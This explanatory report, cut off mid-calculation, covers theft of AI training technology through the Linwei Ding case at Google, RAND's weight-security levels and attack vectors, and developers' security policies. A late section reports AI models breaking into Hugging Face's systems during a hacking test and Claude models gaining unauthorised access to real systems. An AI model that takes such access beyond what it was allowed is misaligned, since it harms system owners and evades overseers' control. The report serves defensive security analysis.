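The best-documented theft of AI training technology took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, copied confidential documents for almost a year while he discussed a job with one Chinese start-up and prepared to found another. The documents described the chips, machines and software Google uses to train and run large models. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The trade secrets in the charges did not include any models or their weights.

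### Seven categories of secrets

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

Prosecutors first put the number of files at more than 500 and later at more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* gives a much lower figure of "more than two thousand pages", which probably covers only the pages that contained the trade secrets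 in the charges.

Prosecutors sorted those secrets into seven categories. Three covered the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs: the inner workings of the chip's four main parts, the machines and systems Google builds around it, and the software that divides work among many TPUs. Two covered the machines and software Google uses for graphics processing units (GPUs), AI chips that it buys from another company. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and its software.

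These designs matter because a large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. If the network is slow or the software divides the work badly, expensive chips sit idle. A company with as many GPUs as Google that coordinates them less well will take longer to train the same model.

Only some of this is training code. The software designs count because training code includes the systems that run large training jobs, but the chip blueprints are hardware. No category covered a model's architecture, its training data or the recipe for training it. Someone with all seven categories would know a lot about how to build and run an AI supercomputer but fairly little about how to train a model on it.

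### How Google found out

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. That November, he circulated a company document that mentioned his team's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

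Google had guards, badge readers, logs of file transfers and software that looked for suspicious behaviour, and it limited access to the most sensitive files to certain employees. It still missed the whole first series of uploads and noticed only a further upload on 2 December 2023, while Ding was in China. Ding told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy.

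On 29 December Google learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, almost eight months after the last of them. Google's logs had recorded the uploads, but nobody had a reason to check them before the pitch.

The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. A week later, agents found more than 1,000 of the files still in his cloud account. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody. So the authorities probably recovered these copies before they spread, which nobody managed with the NovelAI or LLaMA weights, but they could not recover whatever Ding remembered.

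### Why the espionage convictions failed

A grand jury charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 the number of counts rose to fourteen, with one of theft and one of economic espionage for each category. The trial jury convicted him on all counts in three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

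On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after the convictions, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent. Ding argued before trial that the offence also required a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria rejected that argument, Courthouse News reported, so the case depended on what Ding intended or knew when he copied the files.

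The charges covered copying between June 2022 and April 2023, but the clearest evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese state dates from later in 2023. In November he sent colleagues a presentation citing national AI policies. In December he prepared an application to a state talent programme in Shanghai that rewards researchers for bringing knowledge from abroad, and wrote that his product would help China match the international level of computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to sell to government agencies and state universities.

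Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the state. They also argued that his download of the stolen files to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of one continuing crime. Chhabria thought it was a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intent from the later conduct. He regarded the theft as complete by April and told prosecutors that they had never argued to the jury that the December download was itself a theft.

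MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the acquittal order, in which Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". On the thefts, however, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" in June that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

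In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, Adams and Brown (2026) conclude that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent to help a state. But some of the failure was specific to this prosecution, and a better-argued case on similar facts might succeed. Ding's lawyer said the government could have fixed the problem with a few sentences to the jury about December.

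On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today puts it at $25,000.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported on 20 October.

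### What trade secret law counts as harm

US law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't have it. Prosecutors therefore described Google's guards, logs and staff training at length. They also had to show that the files were valuable. Reuters reported that Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

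Ding's lawyers said his copies were personal notes on his own work. They also argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The jurors had to mark on their verdict which documents they considered trade secrets.

Once prosecutors have proved that a trade secret exists, what else they must prove depends on the charge. For theft, they must prove that the accused intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and expected this to injure the owner. Economic espionage requires no proof of economic benefit or injury to the owner, but prosecutors must prove that the accused intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government.

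On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets. That wording follows a law explained in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023). The law's main test requires that the theft has contributed to, or is reasonably likely to result in, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

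| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage | Trade secret sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to benefit? | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, a body it controls or its agent | The foreign target, unless it took part in the theft |
| What other harm counts? | Injury to the owner | None | A significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy |
| Maximum penalty | 10 years and $250,000 per count | 15 years and $5 million per count | Sanctions, without a criminal trial |
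| Result so far | Seven convictions; Ding is appealing | Seven acquittals by the judge; the government is appealing | Five Chinese companies under sanctions |

The State Department sanctioned Ding's company two months after a judge had found no proof that he stole for China. The two decisions are consistent because the department did not have to prove Ding's intent, or prove anything to a jury. The sanctions law applies only to thefts on or after 5 January 2023, when the president signed it, so it does not cover the first seven months of Ding's uploads.

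Neither criminal offence has danger to third parties as an element. Suppose one thief copies a frontier model to sell cheap access to it, and another copies the same model to sell it to people planning a biological attack. Both have committed the same trade secret offence, and prosecutors would have to raise the difference at sentencing or through other charges. A thief who intended only to cause harm, with no economic benefit to anyone, might not be guilty of trade secret theft.

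Under the secrecy requirement, a developer that guards a dangerous model carelessly may have no trade secret to defend, so the law could protect a model least when it is easiest to steal. That is reasonable for a recipe or a customer list, because a careless owner mostly hurts itself, but less reasonable when other people bear much of the damage.

Economic value is also a poor measure of danger, since a model too old to sell can still help someone make a weapon. The restitution in Ding's case suggests that the financial loss can look small when someone copies a secret and is caught early. Google still had its files, and Ding had not yet built a rival system, so there was probably little lost business to compensate.

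Leaving out third parties makes little practical difference for the files Ding took. A cluster management system cannot help anyone make a pathogen, and the designs would endanger the public only if somebody later used them to train a dangerous model. The omission matters much more for weights, which are ready to use. It still leaves a gap for training code, because AI safety laws, which address danger to the public, do not cover that code.

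### What a year of methods is worth

A thief who takes training code rather than weights still has to train a model, but better methods reduce the computing power needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning a developer can reach a given level of capability with about a sixth of the computing power needed a year earlier.

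Take a company that is a year behind in its methods and needs a training run of 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations, to match some model. If it steals the whole year's improvements, it needs

10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

A 90-day training run would take about 15 days on the same chips. The company could instead use the original 10^26 operations to train a considerably stronger model.

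This assumes that the gains lie in something a thief can steal. Some of them probably lie in better training data, which is bulky, or in the judgement of researchers who know which promising ideas to drop. If the stolen files held only half of the sixfold gain (the square root of six, since gains multiply), the thief would need about 2.4 times less computation, but still roughly 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The result also depends heavily on the rate of progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is about a 2.8-fold gain a year, which would leave a run of 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

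The advantage also shrinks. Suppose that publicly known methods trail the victim's by exactly a year and improve at the same sixfold rate. The thief's advantage over an honest competitor t years after the theft is then 6^(1 − t). It starts at six, falls to about 2.4 after six months and is gone after a year. An intruder who keeps access and continues copying can renew the advantage, so a developer loses far more of its methods to a long, undetected intrusion than to a single theft. With weights, one copy of a strong model already gives the thief most of the benefit.

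This arithmetic doesn't fit Ding's files well, because Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations a given capability takes, whereas most of what Ding copied concerned how quickly a data centre performs them. For example, if better coordination raised the share of time that chips spend on useful work from 30% to 40%, a training run would need just as many operations but finish in three quarters of the time. That gain is useful but much smaller than sixfold.

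The more valuable methods may be the ones Ding did not take. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If models that good need so little computing power, more organisations could train one with the right methods.

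Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find new methods largely by running experiments, which need chips. A thief with stolen methods but few chips could therefore catch up with the victim's past work and then fall behind again.

### Whether the methods would have spread anyway

Methods also reach competitors without theft, when researchers publish them, change jobs or develop the same idea independently. Under US trade secret law, a company may work out a rival's secret for itself. China's commerce ministry, objecting to the October sanctions, said the country's AI came from basic research and sustained investment and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The ministry would deny theft whether or not it had happened, but many capable engineers in both countries work on the same problems, and some will surely find the same answers.

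The best evidence that methods spread anyway is the short gap between open-weight and closed models, which suggests that few private methods give a lead of much more than a year. This evidence is imperfect because developers can also catch up by using more chips or by distillation, which need not reveal the original method. If some of them had stolen methods, theft would also partly explain the short gap.

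The argument gets difficult with hiring, because engineers who change jobs inevitably take useful knowledge with them. Employers sometimes go to court over what they may take. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about Grok before a planned move to OpenAI. Because this is a civil suit, xAI rather than the government has to prove the allegations.

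Ding could lawfully have resigned, moved to Shanghai and started an AI infrastructure company using the general skills he had acquired, though his contract barred him from using Google's confidential information. He would have remembered the broad design of the systems he worked on, but not 14,000 pages that included chip instruction sets and specifications for parts of the system other people had built.

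The view that methods spread even without theft is most convincing for short insights. A competitor may be only a few months from finding a better training trick, so stealing it gains the thief little time. Detailed engineering spreads much more slowly, because a rival who knows that a system exists still has to build it, and stolen designs could save years of that work. Such designs also run to thousands of pages, which gives the owner a better chance of catching the thief if someone checks the logs.

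## RAND's security levels and how AI developers use them

Stopping an employee like Ding requires very different defences from stopping a foreign intelligence service. RAND's 2024 study of weight security defines five classes of attacker and a scale of five security levels, one for each class, giving developers and governments a common vocabulary for these differences. Developers now use parts of the scale in their safety policies, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also refers to it. RAND designed the scale for weights, and it covers training code only in passing.

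### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. From the interviews and published sources, it compiled 38 methods of stealing weights, which it calls attack vectors, and sorted them into nine groups.

| Group | Methods | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that nobody has updated |
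| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Using a hidden weakness in the log-in software |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less well-guarded copy |
| Methods specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that has access |
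| People | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND included a method if it found evidence of its use in a real attack. It also accepted methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public proof. Readers have to take those few on trust, but leaving them out would probably have been worse, because the most capable attackers' operations seldom become public.

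Compromised credentials account for only four of the 38 methods, although this count does not measure how often thieves use each one. Each group of methods is a separate route to the same file, so a developer with excellent passwords can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server.

### From attackers to security levels

RAND labels its attacker classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity", and its security levels SL1 to SL5. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

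| Class | Attackers | Level | Some protections added for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Access controls and logs |
| OC2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | SL2 | Storage on servers only; hardware security keys |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | SL3 | Interfaces that resist copying; approval by several people |
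| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | SL4 | Confidential computing; output limits built into hardware |
| OC5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Confidential computing, which first appears at SL4, keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip processes it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read the data.

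The classes describe operations rather than organisations. The top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only their few highest-priority operations count as OC5. When a capable criminal gang attacks targets at random, those attacks count as OC2.

To connect attackers with defences, RAND asked its experts to score the feasibility of each attack method for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score represents the chance that a single operation could succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would require other methods too. The scores also account for whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk.

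Experts reviewed tentative scores, objected to those they thought wrong and debated some of them in workshops. RAND then set the published scores roughly at the centre of expert opinion, rather than calculating averages. It ignored claims that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done.

RAND used the scores to assign most of the protections to security levels. Each of these protections first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the method it blocks. For example, if amateurs scored 1 on a method and opportunistic professionals scored 2, the protection against it would first appear at SL2. RAND then adjusted the results with its experts, because protections interact and some have to back up others that might fail.

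Each score describes a single operation, so a method with a low score can still be a serious danger to a developer that many groups target. If 20 groups try independently and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one steals the weights is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

### Working through the crime syndicates and insiders

OC3, the class to which Ding belongs, is the most mixed of RAND's attacker classes. It includes disgruntled employees, who may know little about hacking but already have access to the building, and crime syndicates, which have skilled hackers but lack that access. RAND groups them together because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the protections only partly overlap.

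For each method, OC3 gets the score of whichever member of the class is best at it. An insider would presumably set the score for abusing permitted access, and a syndicate the score for breaking software. Together, the scores describe a composite attacker stronger than any actual gang or employee.

RAND gives eight methods a score of 1 for OC3 and every class below it, but a higher score for at least one of the state classes. SL3 needs no specific protection against those eight, so it has at most 30 methods to cover. SL1 and SL2 already deal with many of the remaining methods, since amateurs and opportunistic professionals can use them too.

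Most of the measures SL3 adds guard against an attacker who may already be inside. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, fewer people have access to the weights, and those who do work through software that makes copying difficult. People and automated tools monitor that access. The developer also limits how many queries each set of credentials can make, which makes it harder to imitate the model from its answers. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

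These protections might well have stopped Ding from taking a model. They would have done less to protect the files Ding took, because engineers need to read design documents and code. For sensitive material other than weights, RAND recommends more general measures, such as giving employees only the access they need and running a programme to detect insider threats. Google had similar measures but did not detect the uploads for months.

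### Why RAND left training code out

RAND acknowledged that source code, model architecture and training data also matter for security, but limited its study to weights. It did so because of the investment that weights represent, and because architecture and training data are harder to control. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. Developers often lack exclusive control of their training data because much of it comes from public sources or commercial suppliers.

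These are good reasons to start with weights. But a developer can protect its weights to a high level and still leave its methods on shared drives, and the security level alone won't show this. Some protections in every level happen to protect code too. Prompt software updates, for example, keep intruders away from everything on the network. The protections designed to stop copying, such as the restricted interface, don't protect code.

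In 2026, RAND published Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study of algorithmic insights, which its earlier work had left out. If Kaplan is right that better methods have driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities, that omission mattered more by then.

### Work towards the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which it cautiously defined as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. To reach SL5, a developer would need technology that did not yet exist and probably help from national security agencies. RAND also assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret, so a company whose own government spies on domestic businesses has a harder task.

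The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was already enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. The lists of protections for SL4 and SL5 therefore rely much more on informed guesses than the lists for the lower levels.

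One obstacle to SL5 is that a model must be able to respond to users to be useful. RAND would keep weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use, but most copies are in production. RAND recommended developing a device like a hardware security module, the sealed unit that banks use to protect encryption keys. The device could hold the weights and return the model's responses without providing any way to extract the weights.

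*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker et al., July 2026) took up this idea. Its experts ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. The confidential computing project would cover code and data as well as weights, so it is one of the few proposals that would directly protect training code. However, it would protect the code only while the code is running, not when a copy is open on an engineer's laptop.

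The experts also ranked the projects by cost-effectiveness, and neither hardware project was in the top six. A free collection of security guidance came first, followed by specifications for the most demanding red-teaming, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and companies could start on it without waiting for new chips. RAND's original study covered only what developers could do themselves, but this agenda also includes work for governments.

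Anthropic has tried out some of the isolation that SL5 would require. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a "moonshot" project to build a small mock-up of the company's working environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and very few remote connections. In May 2026 the company postponed the project to work on more ordinary improvements, and said it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

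By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026), it reported that it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its staff down, and planned to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not done comparable work on physical security. RAND's SL5 also requires heavy guarding and regular inspection of devices, so the prototypes are still well short of it.

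A second moonshot project checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a working prototype, which could reveal that an intruder had altered or replaced a model. The method does not protect against theft by copying, because copying leaves the original weights unchanged.

### Anthropic's standard of 2025

RAND offered its lists as guidance, not as a certification standard, and did not say which models need which level of security. Developers have tried to answer that question in voluntary safety policies, which call for stronger protections as models' capabilities become more dangerous.

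Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was organised around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that become stricter as models become more capable. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described the security it planned for the third level, ASL-3. Employees would need a colleague's approval for temporary access to model weights, and researchers' tools would not give them direct access to the weights. The company would also plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

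These plans, which Anthropic described as non-binding, included controlling employees' access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before a training run). Anthropic also said it would monitor access to valuable intellectual property as well as weights.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

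Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 the same month. The company had not established that the model needed this protection but could not rule that out, so it adopted the standard as a precaution. In its report on the decision, Anthropic described the security measures as protecting weights against non-state attackers.

The revision was more significant than Anthropic suggested. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop both insiders and crime syndicates. After the change, ASL-3 resembled SL3 for outside attackers but required less protection against employees. Anthropic may have decided that it could not honestly promise to stop a skilled employee with legitimate access, but it lowered the requirement the same month it first had to meet it.

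### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to do the latter. The company argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

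Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, applies this split to security.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
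| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research into extreme security; close monitoring of internal development | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

For the two more dangerous kinds of model, Anthropic therefore recommends a level of security that it does not promise to reach itself. This is more candid than making a promise it expects to break, but readers cannot infer from the mention of SL4 how well Anthropic protects its own weights.

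The recommendation for models that automate AI research also fits poorly with RAND's definitions. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that theft of weights will not help even teams "backed by top-tier states" cause a catastrophe, which it says would probably mean SL4. But SL4 is meant to protect against states' standard operations, and a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority for any capable intelligence service, so RAND's scale would call for SL5.

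Anthropic adds that the security needed depends on the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. SL4 might be enough against the remaining attackers if the most capable states all joined such a regime and kept to it, but it probably isn't enough if they don't.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on a document Anthropic published in August, explains that the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. According to Anthropic, no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

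The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing traffic, approval by two people for access to weights, and a rule that staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. It redacted caveats about six of them without revealing which six. Hiding weaknesses from thieves is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether the caveats concern small exceptions or large gaps.

Anthropic expects the task to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at suppliers whose security varies. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, its other defences also make stealing weights more attractive, because stricter customer checks and barriers to distillation leave fewer other ways to get the model without its safeguards.

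Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but it has not published the list. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. It also warns that it cannot guarantee a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

The policy refers to theft of weights but never to theft of training code. This omission makes sense for the first two kinds of model in the table, because Anthropic wrote the policy to prevent catastrophes and code on its own cannot help anyone make a weapon. It makes less sense for models that automate AI research, because a state that stole the methods for training such a model, and had enough chips, could build its own.

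Two items in the roadmap would still help protect code. Anthropic wants its security improvements to cover attempts to compromise "model training" as well as weights. It also plans, by January 2027, to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. Such a search might have found Ding's uploads much earlier.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other developers

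OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that each commits its developer to protecting weights from increasingly sophisticated attackers as its models' capabilities become more worrying. RAND had noted in 2024 that policies of this kind, including OpenAI's, did not yet contain concrete security plans.

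The phrase "increasingly sophisticated" does not specify which attackers a developer will eventually stop. They could be crime syndicates or foreign intelligence services, which would cost far more to stop. The commitment that METR describes also mentions only weights, not code. The best guide to the attackers that developers exclude is Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop the most capable states. That is a company's opinion of its competitors, but it fits RAND's view that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and the doubts about AI data centres in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

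The most systematic comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score, a reason and suggested improvements for every criterion.

Anthropic scored highest overall, with only 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. The policies would therefore score much higher if companies copied one another, but they still wouldn't be good by the standards of older industries.

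The assessment covers protection against theft under "risk treatment", where the median score was 21% and the best combined score was 54%. Risk treatment also includes safeguards against misuse and methods of demonstrating that a model is safe, so a low score does not necessarily mean weak security.

As Stelling and colleagues point out, the scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do or how well it works. This is a serious limitation for security, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. A company with excellent security and a short policy would score badly. All six researchers work or worked at SaferAI, and they scored companies against a framework from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos. The assessment also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy.

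Its criticism of vague wording does not depend on the scores. Many policies say that a company "may consider" an important step, or will take it "as appropriate", and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

The first of the ten controls on Anthropic's list relies on the size of model weights, the physical property that most clearly separates them from other things thieves take. A developer limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so copying a whole model takes a long time. RAND's SL4 calls for building such limits into hardware, so that an intruder who has taken over the software can't change them.

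Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. It occupies 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte, which is 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) a second, copying it takes

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours.

At 10 megabits (10^7 bits) a second, the same copy takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. The other assets are so small that neither speed would be a practical obstacle to copying them.

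| What leaves | Approximate size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 14,000 pages of plain text | 42 megabytes | A third of a second | 34 seconds |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | Under a fiftieth of a second | 1.6 seconds |
| A stolen key | 100 bytes | Under a millionth of a second | Under a thousandth of a second |

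The sizes assume 3,000 characters per page of text and 40 per line of code. Ding's 14,000 pages probably took up more space, because design documents contain diagrams. But even if they were a hundred times larger than estimated, transferring them out would take less than an hour at the slower speed.

The time needed to transfer weights also depends on how the developer or thief stores them. At the slower speed, a quantised copy with half a byte per weight would take 4.6 days, while a copy with two bytes per weight would take more than 18 days. Models may also grow, as RAND expected, which would help the defender.

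RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, and the arithmetic partly supports both sides. Some considered the limits extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

Limiting the output of a single copy of a model to ten megabits a second would hardly inconvenience its users, because its answers are mostly text, which takes up little space. A token, the word fragment a language model produces at each step, takes roughly four bytes. Ten megabits is 1.25 million bytes, so the limit allows about 310,000 tokens a second, enough for some 3,000 people each receiving 100 tokens a second.

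But a popular service runs many copies of a model. A thousand machines with the same limit could together send 10 gigabits a second, enough to transfer a terabyte in about 13 minutes. A developer therefore has to monitor the total outgoing data as well as each machine's, and has to allow a total high enough to serve all its customers. It also sometimes has to move complete models between data centres, and these transfers might be hard to distinguish from a theft. Strict limits are probably much easier to impose on a research system with a few hundred users than on a public service.

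Slowing a thief down also helps only if someone notices in time. Nine days may be enough for a company whose staff promptly investigate unusual traffic, but it would have made little difference against the intruders in the Google study who kept their access for more than a year and a half.

A traffic limit can't stop a thief from taking a hundred-byte key, but the developer can cancel the key afterwards. Neither defence works well for training code.

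### When the intruder is an AI system

OpenAI (2026) reports that its own models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities, so threat models now have to include AI systems as possible intruders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also refers to three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

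An AI system that attacks the machines it runs on doesn't fit neatly into RAND's scale, which ranks attackers by the resources and skills behind an operation. A system working inside a developer's network already has some of an insider's access, and may also be able to find unknown software flaws, as a well-funded hacking group would. The experts who advised Gekker and colleagues ranked work on this threat fifth for cost-effectiveness.

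Human attackers can use capable models too. RAND's feasibility scores describe what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some scores might change substantially. A gang with a strong hacking model may now manage digital attacks that only states could carry out then, although the model would be little help with an armed break-in. Under RAND's rule, SL3 must cover any attack method that scores above 1 for crime syndicates, so a developer that met SL3 in 2024 and has not changed its security since may no longer meet it.

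## How MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and NIST classify model theft

Public threat catalogues give security teams at different companies shared names for attacks. An entry usually describes the attack and suggests some defences. Investigators use the entries to describe what an intruder did, and companies check them for attacks they have no defence against. Both can easily overlook an attack that has no entry.

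The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, published by MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government. MITRE (2026) says ATT&CK is based on real-world observations and that its users include both small organisations and some of the largest companies. MITRE also publishes ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. The other two publishers are OWASP, a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers write security guidance, and NIST, the US standards agency.

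A hypothetical theft shows how the catalogues differ. An intruder obtains an engineer's cloud key, logs in to an AI developer's systems, and copies the newest model's weights and the repository holding its training code. The developer still has the originals and revokes the key the next morning, but the intruder keeps the copies.

### Copying a file and reconstructing a model

The intruder in this example copies a file. Someone could also take much of a model's value through distillation, using only the model's answers. Security catalogues usually call this "model extraction" when the owner has not allowed it.

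Copying a model's files reproduces it exactly, while reconstructing it from its answers produces only an imitation. OWASP's original entry on model theft, *LLM10*, notes that nobody can completely replicate a language model by questioning it, partly because some of its answers will be nonsense. Anyone attempting this also needs another model to start from and enough chips to train it.

These thefts call for different defences. Suppose an imitator needs a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At about four bytes a token, the answers take up

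10^6 × 10^3 × 4 = 4 × 10^9 bytes,

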